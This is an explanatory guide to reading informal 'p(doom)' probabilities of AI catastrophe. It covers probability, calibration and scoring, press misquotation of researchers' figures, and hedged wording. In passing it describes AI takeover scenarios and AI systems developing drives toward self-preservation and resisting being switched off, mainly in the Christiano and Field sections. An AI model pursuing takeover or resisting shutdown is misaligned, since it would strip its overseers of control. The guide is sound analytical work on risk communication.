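# How to read informal probability statements about AI risk

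## What an informal probability of AI catastrophe is

An informal probability of AI catastrophe is a figure that someone gives in an interview, talk or post for the chance that artificial intelligence will do humanity enormous and lasting harm. Researchers at AI companies, chief executives, philosophers and journalists all give such figures. In September 2026, for example, Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10% in a post on X, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. An *informal estimate* is a figure like his, given without a fixed question, a written method or later scoring.

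People in the field call such a figure their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), distinguishes catastrophic from existential risks, as many researchers do. A catastrophic risk would harm roughly a tenth of the world's population, but recovery would be possible. In an existential catastrophe, humanity dies out or permanently loses the future it could have had, for instance under a regime that nobody can remove. A p(doom) usually refers to existential catastrophe, but not always, and King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, advises anyone talking to a numerate listener to drop the term and describe the exact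 class of events instead.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is in a comment of 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning where people were already debating the dangers of advanced AI. The commenter, a programmer named Tim Tyler, was criticizing informal estimates of the probability that the world would end from any cause. He wondered why "p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated", and he suspected that the people who announced high figures wanted attention. One of his examples was the probability of 0.5 that the astronomer Martin Rees gave near the start of his book *Our Final Century*. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, which relays a New York Times account, credits the later spread of the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone.

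For about fourteen years, mostly forum members and AI researchers used the term p(doom). Then OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, well-known scientists began to warn about AI in public, and reporters started using the term. By July, ABC News' *AI’s dark in-joke* (2023) had explained to Australian readers why AI experts kept asking each other for their p(doom), and the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023) had written in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* that executives and safety researchers had been offering such predictions for months. In December the New York Times called p(doom) a "morbid new statistic", and explainers followed within days.

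Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI’s latest apocalypse metric* (2023) offered to help readers work out their own score. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) described the term as a way to signal an opinion, and people with high figures as "doomers". When someone's figure closely matches the views of their camp, it may partly reflect their allegiance to that camp.

The term P(doom) got the most attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Hubinger gave his own probability estimate in support of it. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream".

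### How far apart the figures are

Published figures run from almost nothing to near certainty. In the table below, a dash means that the figure circulates without that detail.

| Speaker | Figure | Date | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher, formerly at Meta | under 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | – | – |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | the next decade | – |
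| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer and Nobel laureate | 10% to 20% | late 2024 | human extinction | 30 years | – |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | – | – |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | about 50% | April 2023 | humanity irreversibly spoils its future | 10 years from the building of powerful AI | powerful AI exists |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | undated; on a list of September 2026 | human extinction | – | – |

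Hinton gave his range on BBC radio, as NDTV reported. Amodei gave his to Axios, and Christiano published his in a blog post. Yudkowsky's comes from a list in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which defines doom as extinction.

LeCun's figure and Yudkowsky's differ by a factor of more than nine thousand. Part of that gap is real disagreement, but part of it probably arises because the six people were answering different questions. A chart called *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* carries a warning against direct comparison for this reason. Even one person can give different figures for different questions without changing their mind. A list kept by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has two 2020 estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord. He gave 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and 20% for humanity failing to survive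 in charge of its own future, given that something more intelligent than people arrives this century.

### Probability as a degree of belief

A probability can express either a frequency or a *degree of belief*, also called a *credence*. A credence is how strongly a person expects something, on a scale from 0 (certain that it will not happen) to 1 (certain that it will). An airline passenger's chance of dying in a crash is a frequency, which people can calculate because they have counted flights and crashes for a century. Nobody can calculate a frequency for AI catastrophe, because it has never happened. Shendruk concludes that a p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign", and she is right that no count lies behind it, but it can still express a credence.

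Betting helps explain what an informal probability means. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* gives the example of a sports fan who thinks a team has a 20% chance of beating an opponent it has never played. For that fan, 4 to 1 are fair odds. Ten $10 bets on such teams would, on average, lose eight times, costing $80, and win twice, bringing in $80. The fan can therefore judge which bets are worth taking without a record of past matches between the teams. The explainer also warns that people's figures may drift with whatever they are thinking about, even when they have learned nothing new.

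Lists of p(doom) figures tend to blur the distinction between credences and frequencies. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, puts figures from Amodei and others on the same scale as the risk from one trigger pull in Russian roulette and the yearly risk of a shark attack. Amodei's figure is his own judgment of how likely catastrophe is, while the Russian roulette figure is calculated from the number of chambers in the revolver.

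One reason to state a number is that words hide disagreement. The same explainer points out that two people may both call themselves optimistic about AI when one means a risk below 1% and the other a risk below 20%. Another reason is that governments have to choose which dangers to work on, and a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would put AI at the top of any list. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, accept the second reason and think numerical forecasting is generally a good thing. But they worry that people trust a number more than a vague remark, even when the number is only a guess, because most probabilities people meet come from some tested method. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, any sensible person would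 ask for the evidence.

Both sides have a point, because a number can report a belief precisely even when very little evidence supports that belief. Hinton told CNN, in remarks that Axios quotes, that anyone who gives figures like his own is making a "wild guess" from gut feeling.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A track record can make a credence more than a guess. If a forecaster is *calibrated*, about 10 of every 100 claims she makes at 10% come true, and about 70 of every 100 she makes at 70%. With 100 independent claims at 10%, chance could easily make the count 7 or 13, but 30 would show that her probabilities were far too low.

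Calibration is a property of a whole record of forecasts, so a single claim is not enough to judge it. It is also fairly easy to achieve without being useful. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says "10%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones. For one forecast it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

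Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event fails to happen, and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. For a record of many forecasts, the score is the average. (Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every value.)

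The squaring has a useful consequence. Take the forecaster whose 100 claims at 10% produced exactly ten events. Her average is (10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.09. Had she said 0% each time to sound reassuring, she would have scored 0.10, and had she said 50% to sound alarming, 0.25. In general, if a person believes p and announces q, the score she should expect is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is smallest when q equals p. Over many forecasts she does best by saying what she thinks.

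These methods are of little use for judging forecasts of extinction. Suppose one person gives a 10% probability of human extinction by September 2036 and another gives 1%. If humanity survives to that date, the first forecast scores 0.01 and the second 0.0001, which are both very good. The first person gave survival a 90% probability and the second 99%, so survival favours the second forecast by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to record the first forecast's much worse score of 0.81.

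### Three sources of numbers

An informal estimate usually answers an improvised question. According to NDTV, when an interviewer on the *Today* programme asked Hinton whether his views on an AI apocalypse had changed, he replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%". A listener has to infer from the conversation which event he meant and over what period.

A *survey answer* is a response to a written question put to many people in the same words. AI Impacts ran the best-known survey in 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published peer-reviewed work, as IT Brew (2024) reported. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within 100 years. The median (middle) answer was 5%, and the mean was 14.4% because a minority of very high answers raised it. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* discusses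 a survey from December 2024 that found a median of 10% for extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter of the researchers in that survey answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more.

Surveys fix the wording of the question and make it much harder for a reader to single out one alarming or reassuring estimate, but they don't show that the respondents know the answer. Shendruk points out that the 2023 survey team saw signs that its experts do not forecast accurately across the questions it asked.

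A *scored forecast* answers a precisely worded question with a deadline, and someone grades it once the outcome is known. Organisers can use these scores to identify *superforecasters*, people who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and AI experts, about threats to humanity and the risk of extinction by 2100. Nobody can grade the extinction forecasts for decades. Superforecasters earned their records on shorter-term questions, and how well that skill carries over is unknown.

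Some figures fall between these types. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote a long report that breaks the route to an AI catastrophe into steps, and AI Impacts lists his 2022 update as above 10% by 2070. His figure comes with an event, a deadline and an argument that critics can dispute step by step. That is more than most podcast answers have, but the figure has not been scored for accuracy.

A reader who meets an informal estimate can ask eight questions about it, in this order:

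1. What exactly did the speaker say, on what date, and about which event, period and condition?
2. If the speaker hedged, with "roughly" or "my gut says", which part of the claim does the hedge weaken?
3. Did reporters keep the hedge, and what do audiences take from the number with or without it?
4. Is the figure a round or familiar one, such as 50% or 10%, that people reach for when they have no better answer?
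5. Did the speaker meet another number, or a different question, just before answering?
6. What do forecasters with a scored record say about the same event?
7. How far should the figure move the reader's own estimate?
8. Which arguments or decisions can the figure support?

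## Find out what was said, and about which event

Most people see informal estimates second-hand, in a headline, a list or somebody else's post, which often leaves out an important detail. Before judging the number, a reader should find the speaker's own words and write down the date, the event, the *horizon* (the period within which the event must happen for the statement to be true) and the *condition* (whatever the speaker assumes, for example that someone builds superhuman AI). If the speaker left one of these out, the reader should leave it blank.

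A quotation in a headline is no substitute for the original statement. On 31 May 2023, the BBC ran a headline saying that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and prominent voice on AI risk, felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he never said this to the BBC or anyone else. He had been trying to describe a psychological difficulty.

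### The Hubinger post and its press versions

Evan Hubinger's September 2026 estimate is good for practice because the original is public and short. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes it. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI smarter than the most capable people) and was not clearly on track to solve the problem.

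The event is the death of all humans, which is narrower than the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The period ends in September 2036. The 10% figure is a lower bound, so someone who believes 11% and someone who believes 60% could both have written it. Hubinger stated no condition, so his figure already allows for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence by 2036. He wrote "we" in the first sentence but "I personally" when giving the number, so the post doesn't present 10% as the company's estimate or his colleagues'.

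Financial Express makes this last point explicitly. It also reports a follow-up in which Hubinger said that the risk from today's models is low. The follow-up doesn't change the 10% estimate, but it clarifies that the estimate is about systems companies may build over the next ten years, not present-day chatbots.

Journalists then reworded the post, and several of their versions mean something different. The table below includes a Fox Business article by McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, and a television interview on TPT, a public broadcaster in Minnesota.

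| Version | Whose estimate | Figure | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | his own | >10% | the next decade |
| CBS News, headline | an Anthropic researcher's | more than 10% | – |
| McGreevy, headline | an Anthropic researcher's | over 10% | the next decade |
| McGreevy, title of the web page | a "senior Anthropic official" | greater than 10% | – |
| Los Angeles Times, summary | "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" | more than 10% | "this decade" |
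| Axios, opening sentence | "AI researchers" | "non-zero" | the next decade |
| TPT, interviewer | "he", apparently Jacob Coxon | "roughly 10 percent" | – |

The summary in the Los Angeles Times changes the meaning most. It says "this decade", which ends in 2029 or 2030, so the deadline moves from ten years away to three or four. The body of the article correctly attributes the estimate to Hubinger alone and gives the deadline as "within the next decade". It also quotes Coxon, the colleague whose resignation prompted the post, as saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Coxon gave no number, and the summary may have combined his deadline with Hubinger's estimate.

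The other changes are smaller but still matter. Fox Business writes in its page title that the official "admits" the risk, as if Hubinger had disclosed something the company knew rather than stated his own belief. "Roughly 10 percent" turns a minimum into a central estimate. "Non-zero" fits almost anyone's view, including Yann LeCun's figure of under 0.01%. Financial Express is careful about the rest, but it merges Hubinger's two sentences into one inside quotation marks, then quotes the second correctly a line later.

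The reports even differ on the day. CBS News, reporting from London, says Wednesday, and Axios says Tuesday. Time zones may explain this, since Tuesday evening in San Francisco is Wednesday morning in London.

### Errors in lists

A list of p(doom) figures usually gives only a name, a number and perhaps a date. Mistakes in it are hard to spot because it leaves out most of the original statement.

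One forum post of this kind credits Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, with an estimate of about 10%. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* shows that the number came from Fridman, who interviewed Pichai in June 2025. At 44 minutes, Fridman said, "I would say my p(doom) is about 10%," and then asked for Pichai's. Pichai gave no figure, but argued that if the danger were really high, all of humanity would at some point unite to reduce it. The poster had built a tool that searches 392 podcast episodes. A search for "p(doom)" could easily return Fridman's statement from an episode labelled with Pichai's name.

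A quotation can also mislead when the words are nearly right. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) quotes Pichai as optimistic, "but ... the underlying risk is actually pretty high". In the transcript, he mentions the risk first, and the "but" introduces his faith that humanity will rise to meet the moment. The shortened quotation makes him end on alarm instead of reassurance.

The date given for an estimate can also be wrong. A popular online table of p(doom) figures lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, at about 5–50% and dates the figure 23 May 2025. According to LessWrong, Legg gave that range in 2011, in a series of interviews that Alexander Kruel began that year. The table's reference shows that 23 May 2025 is the day an editor looked up the interview. A reader of the table would take the range for a senior Google scientist's recent view, though he gave it before any of today's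 chatbots existed.

People have also quoted Legg's answer without its event, time horizon and condition. Kruel had asked him how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. Legg said that it depended a lot on definitions. For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

The same table gives 10–90% for Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It cites a 2022 post in which Karnofsky discussed a scenario where transformative AI arrives very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. This is a view about how confident people should be, and his own estimate could be much narrower. The blogger Scott Alexander put Karnofsky at 50% in a March 2023 list, which SSC Podcast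 (2023) reproduces, but warned that the figure was an answer to "a somewhat related question".

A reader can find all of these errors in a few minutes by opening the reference, searching for the number, and checking who is speaking and what the question was. If nobody can find the original statement, the figure should carry very little weight.

### What counts as the bad outcome

In September 2025 the journalist Jim VandeHei asked Dario Amodei for his p(doom) on stage in Washington. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", as Axios reported. Axios explained p(doom) to its readers as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei did not say that. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* gives its reporter's fairly broad interpretation of what he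 meant, which covers threats to societal systems, existential risks, badly misused AI and runaway outcomes.

Amodei's two figures add up to 100%, which, taken literally, leaves no room for a middling future. Either he was speaking loosely or his 25% covers some outcomes well short of extinction. Since extinction would count as things going really, really badly, his probability of extinction can be at most 25%, but we can't tell from the remark how much lower it is. He also didn't give a time horizon or a condition. The online table that misdates Legg lists "10–25%" for Amodei under the date of this event, although 25% was the only figure for a bad outcome that Axios reported from it.

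Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, has gone further than almost anyone in separating the events. In April 2023 he published a set of estimates because people kept asking him for the probability of "a really bad outcome" and the answer depended on which outcome they meant. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces them in full. Three of the figures are totals:

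- **AI takeover: 22%.** This is 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build, plus 7% for a takeover by still smarter systems that those AIs build later.
- **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%.** This is 11% for deaths because of a takeover, plus 9% for other causes, such as a more destructive war.
- **Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%.** This is the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without a takeover, and another 15% for other ways of going wrong, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

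By "powerful" he meant powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and by "most humans" he meant more than half. The totals overlap, so adding 22, 20 and 46 would count some futures two or three times. Rearranged into outcomes that exclude each other, his figures look like this (the 11% for takeovers that most people survive comes from subtracting 11 from 22):

| Outcome | Probability | Takeover? | Most humans dead? | Future spoiled? |
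|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% | yes | yes | yes |
| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11% | yes | no | yes |
| No takeover, but most humans die | 9% | no | yes | yes |
| Neither, but humanity spoils its future some other way | 15% | no | no | yes |
| None of these | 54% | no | no | no |
| **Total for each "yes"** | | **22%** | **20%** | **46%** |

The table separates the estimates more cleanly than the original did. When a reader asked whether the 7% also fell within ten years, Christiano replied that almost all of the takeover probability did, and that his views were not precise enough to separate the two. When he added up the 46%, he also called the 9% "additional extinction probability", although a few lines earlier it had been the probability that most humans would die. He later agreed that this was imprecise.

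On 3 May 2023, a week after the post, The Independent ran a headline saying that a "ChatGPT creator" saw a 50% chance of AI ending in "doom". The closest figure in the post is the 46%. About a third of that involves neither a takeover nor mass death, and most newspaper readers probably don't picture such outcomes when they read "doom". Alexander's list, published a month before the post, gave Christiano's estimate as 10–20% without specifying the event or the time horizon.

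The two numbers probably describe different events, though someone who saw both would conclude that Christiano had roughly tripled his estimate within six weeks. The 10–20% range fits both his 15% for takeover by AI that humans build and his 20% for the death of most humans. Even people who followed his work closely had lost track of his estimates. One reader, whose own figure for a spoiled future was 80–90%, told him in a comment on the post that he had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%.

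When a speaker gives probabilities for two events and one event contains the other, dividing the smaller figure by the larger gives the chance of the narrower event if the broader one happens. In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. Extinction is a kind of doom, so his figures imply at least a 75% chance that doom, if it comes, means extinction before 2050. A reader of Christiano's post objected that this looked far too high. In Christiano's figures, the death of most humans makes up 20 of the 46 points, or 43%, and literal extinction would presumably make up less. The two men therefore disagree about what a bad future looks like, which a reader couldn't tell from their headline figures of 12% and 46%.

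### What the speaker took for granted

Some estimates hold only if something else happens first. "If anyone builds superhuman AI this century, there is a 30% chance of catastrophe" is a *conditional* probability. To compare it with an *unconditional* one such as Hubinger's, a reader has to multiply by the probability that the condition comes true, and then add the risk that remains if it does not:

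P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if built) × P(built) + P(catastrophe if not built) × P(not built)

Suppose the reader thinks that superhuman AI has a 60% chance of arriving this century, and that the risk without it is 1%. Combined with the speaker's 30% estimate of the risk if it does arrive, this gives an overall risk of 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.184, or about 18%. The second term is small here, but it would be larger for a speaker who worries about terrorists using weaker AI. If the speaker never said how likely superhuman AI is to arrive this century, the 18% combines the speaker's estimate with the reader's, and nobody should quote it as the speaker's own.

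Toby Ord's two figures from 2020, 10% and 20%, show how much a condition can matter. Only the 20% assumes that something more intelligent than people arrives this century. Someone who puts the chance of that arrival at 50%, and assumes there is no such risk without it, would halve the 20% and get 10%. The match is only approximate, because the two figures' events and time horizons aren't quite the same.

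Bengio's estimate of 2023 is unusual because he gave some of its parts. He told ABC News in July of that year that he "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". According to ABC, his inputs included:

1. a 50% probability that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade;
2. a probability above 50% that AI itself, or people using it, would then turn it against humanity at scale;
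3. a probability of "maybe 50 per cent" that humanity could hold off such attacks, which leaves 50% that it could not.

If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the probabilities multiply. With 50% for the middle step, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, and with 100% it is 25%. Bengio's 20% lies between them and corresponds to a middle step of 80%. This reconstruction is consistent with his figure, but ABC's word "included" means he may have used other inputs too.

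A reader learns much more from the parts than from the total. The event includes attacks by people, so it is wider than AI acting on its own. The decade applies to the arrival of human-level AI, and the catastrophe itself has no stated deadline. The product leaves out futures in which human-level AI arrives after 2033, so Bengio's full probability of an eventual AI catastrophe could well have been higher. A reader who disagrees can also identify which step they dispute. Someone who accepts the second and third steps but thought human-level AI within the decade was 90% likely would arrive at 36%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives his 20% without the three inputs, so its readers can't see what the estimate covers or recalculate it.

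Estimates are also often conditional on what people do about the danger. In a comment on Christiano's post, one reader put the risk at 95% or more if AI governance was absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano replied that he would put the probability of a takeover by AI that humans build at about 50% if no one tried to prevent it, compared with his unconditional 15%. His 15% therefore already assumes a good deal of prevention, and it would be a mistake to lower it further to account for safety researchers' work.

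He also warned that "no effort" is hard to define, because companies have their own reasons to keep their products under control. The reader then explained that he had meant a different condition, that whatever people tried turned out to be insufficient, which comes close to assuming the catastrophe. Both people were well informed, wrote carefully and replied to each other directly, yet for several messages they attached their numbers to different conditions.

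Conditions matter just as much when the speaker gives no number. According to Axios, Christiano wrote in September 2026 that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if it builds one without more robust alignment, and that most people "could die" if that happens. The headline "Christiano expects AI to kill most people" would omit the condition about alignment and turn "could die" into a prediction.

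### Converting between horizons

Hubinger's horizon is ten years and Geoffrey Hinton's, in late 2024, was thirty. To put such figures on the same footing, the simplest assumption is that the risk is the same every year. If P is the probability of the event within T years, then

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

risk over N years = 1 − (1 − P)^(N/T)

A 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year. At the same rate, the risk is 27% over thirty years and 65% over a century. The thirty-year risk is slightly less than 30% because humanity faces each decade's risk only if it survived the decades before. The chance of surviving all three decades is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

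The conversion shows how much the slip in the Los Angeles Times summary matters. A 10% risk by the end of 2029 would mean roughly 3% a year, three times the yearly risk in the post. It also separates figures that sound alike. Axios wrote that influential people, Hinton among them, had echoed Hubinger's position for years, and cited Hinton's 10–20%. At constant risk, 10–20% over thirty years is only about 3.5–7% over ten. Hubinger's floor is higher than the top of that range. (The same passage has Elon Musk at up to 20%, with no horizon to convert.)

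For AI, though, constant yearly risk is often a poor assumption. It suits dangers like asteroid strikes, where the risk is about the same every year. Most people who fear AI catastrophe expect the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet, so the yearly risk should be low until someone builds them and then jump. This is why Christiano counts his ten years from when powerful AI is built. If he expected such AI in fifteen years, a 20% risk in the ten years after that would imply almost no risk over the next decade and most of the 20% over the next thirty years. The thirty-year risk couldn't be calculated from the risk over the next decade alone.

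When a probability covers a period that starts with an invention, putting a calendar date on it requires a forecast of when the invention will arrive, which speakers occasionally give. In the same 2011 interview, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, provided that no global catastrophe halted progress. Multiplying this by his 5–50% for extinction within a year of human-level AI gives about a 2.5–25% chance of extinction by 2029. This estimate is rough because it ignores his proviso and the words "badly done", and assumes that an early arrival is as dangerous as a late one.

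The risk may also be concentrated in the early years because the speaker is unsure how hard advanced AI is to control. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-nine chance that it is practically impossible to control. In that case, they give humanity a 90% chance of dying out within ten years, and otherwise they see no danger. The ten-year risk is then 1/9 × 0.9 = 10%, the same as in the example above. But the thirty-year risk is only about 11%, because if humanity survives the first ten years, AI is very probably not that hard to control. The constant-risk formula would give 27%.

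If people respond to rising danger by cooperating against it, as Pichai argues, the risk in later years also depends on how frightening the earlier ones were. A reader who converts an estimate to a different time horizon should therefore say which assumption they used, and should trust the result less the further the new horizon is from the one the speaker gave. Converting a ten-year estimate to twelve years is fairly safe, but the result of converting it to a hundred depends mostly on the assumption.

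### When experts still disagree

If two estimates share the same event, horizon and condition, a large gap between them is a real disagreement. One popular explanation for such gaps is that sceptical experts have never encountered the arguments for AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for evidence of this in a survey of AI researchers and engineers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about 9% worked on AI safety.

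In Field's survey, respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. One of the ideas was *instrumental convergence*, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field never asked for a probability, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the gap between, say, LeCun's figure and Hubinger's comes from any particular cause.

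Unfamiliarity was weakly associated with scepticism. The better respondents knew instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so knowledge of the concept accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the answers (−0.23 squared is about 0.05). The difference was larger on one practical question. Among respondents who knew *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

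Correlations like these do not show that learning the concepts changes minds. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and some take jobs in safety research, where they learn the vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the same Cambridge fellowship programme as Field.

The survey included a small experiment on this point. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings raised it no more than the news article did. A few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached the questions that followed, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. But the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change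 their minds if they heard the arguments explained.

Field found a clearer divide in how respondents picture AI. One group sees it as a tool and tends to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group sees advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. These beliefs correlate more strongly with each other than any of them does with knowledge of instrumental convergence. This is partly logical, since someone who thinks AI will never have goals has little reason to worry about switching it off. The survey does not explain how people come to hold either view.

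Field nevertheless concludes that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the premises. That goes further than a correlation of −0.23 and an experiment with no clear effect can support. The paper also shows why summaries need checking against their source. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and others had heard of it but knew less.

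When two experts give very different probabilities, the most useful thing to find out is probably what kind of AI each has in mind. If one says 1% while imagining a better search engine and the other says 30% while imagining a rival species, they disagree about what companies will build, but they may disagree much less about how dangerous each of those things would be.

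## Work out what the speaker's hedge qualifies

People rarely give a bare number when someone asks them how likely an AI catastrophe is. They add a hedge such as "about", "I think" or "my gut says", and these hedges can qualify different things. A speaker may hedge because they can't choose between 15% and 25%, or because they have settled on a figure but don't want anyone to take it for their employer's. The table below sorts hedges by what they qualify.

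| What the hedge weakens | Words | Speaker and date | Event and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The size of the number | "around, like, 20 per cent" | Yoshua Bengio, July 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic"; no deadline |
| The speaker's commitment | "I personally think it is >10%" | Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans; the next decade |
| The method | "just gut" | Geoffrey Hinton, June 2025, of his 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity; no period |
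| The stability of the figure | "One day I might say 50%, the next I might say 66%" | Paul Christiano, April 2023 | an illustration, tied to no single event |
| The whole exercise | "Big enough to take seriously" | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, October 2025 | "doom", undefined; no period |

Hinton's words come from a podcast interview in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025). Altman's come from a note in the popular online table that misdates Shane Legg. The table lists Altman at "above 0%".

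Speakers often hedge in several ways at once. In April 2023 Christiano said on the Bankless podcast that "maybe you're getting more up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, as Fortune (2023) reported. "Maybe" weakens his commitment to the claim, and "more up to" makes the number less exact. The Independent probably took its headline about a 50% chance of "doom" from this remark rather than from the 46% in his blog post. Christiano later explained that he wrote the post largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he quoted on a podcast.

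### Approximators and shields

Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, studied how doctors in a large pediatric intensive-care unit discussed cases with one another when the medicine was uncertain. They distinguished two kinds of hedge. An *approximator* changes what the sentence claims, as in "His feet were sort of blue". A *shield* leaves the claim unchanged but shows how committed the speaker is to it, as in "I think his feet were blue". Both examples appear in *Hedging*, a survey of linguistic research on the subject.

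"About 20%" contains an approximator, which makes the number less exact. The phrase accurately reports a credence of 18% or 23%, but not one of 60%. "I think it's 20%" contains a shield. According to the philosophy paper *Hedged testimony*, a speaker who adds "I think" presents the same content but backs it less forcefully.

A reader therefore shouldn't lower a number because of a shield. Hubinger's "I personally think" does not turn 10% into 8%. The 10% already expresses his uncertainty about whether AI will kill everyone, and the shield indicates how strongly he stands behind that figure. Lowering it would also assume that unsure speakers always guess too high, when they could just as easily guess too low.

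Gribanova and Gaidukova's *Hedging in different types of discourse* applies the scheme to political speeches and to interviews, where many informal estimates originate. It divides hedges more finely, calling "about" a *rounder*, "I think" a *plausibility shield*, and "according to" an *attribution shield*. Journalists use attribution shields constantly. A reporter who writes "according to Hinton, 10–20%" has taken no position on whether 10–20% is reasonable.

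The linguist Skelton objected in 1988 that the distinction between approximators and shields "seems to be sustainable only in the abstract", and spoken estimates partly support him. Bengio's "like" may round the 20%, signal that he doesn't want people to hold him to it, or just fill a pause. It is safer to treat an ambiguous hedge as an approximator and allow for a wider range, because doing so mistakenly loses only a little precision, while ignoring a real approximator credits the speaker with a claim they never made.

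### Knowable and random uncertainty

A speaker's wording may also be a clue to where the uncertainty comes from. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which better information could in principle remove, from *aleatory* uncertainty, which people attribute to randomness. Not knowing whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile is epistemic uncertainty, since you can look it up, while not knowing how a fair coin will land is aleatory.

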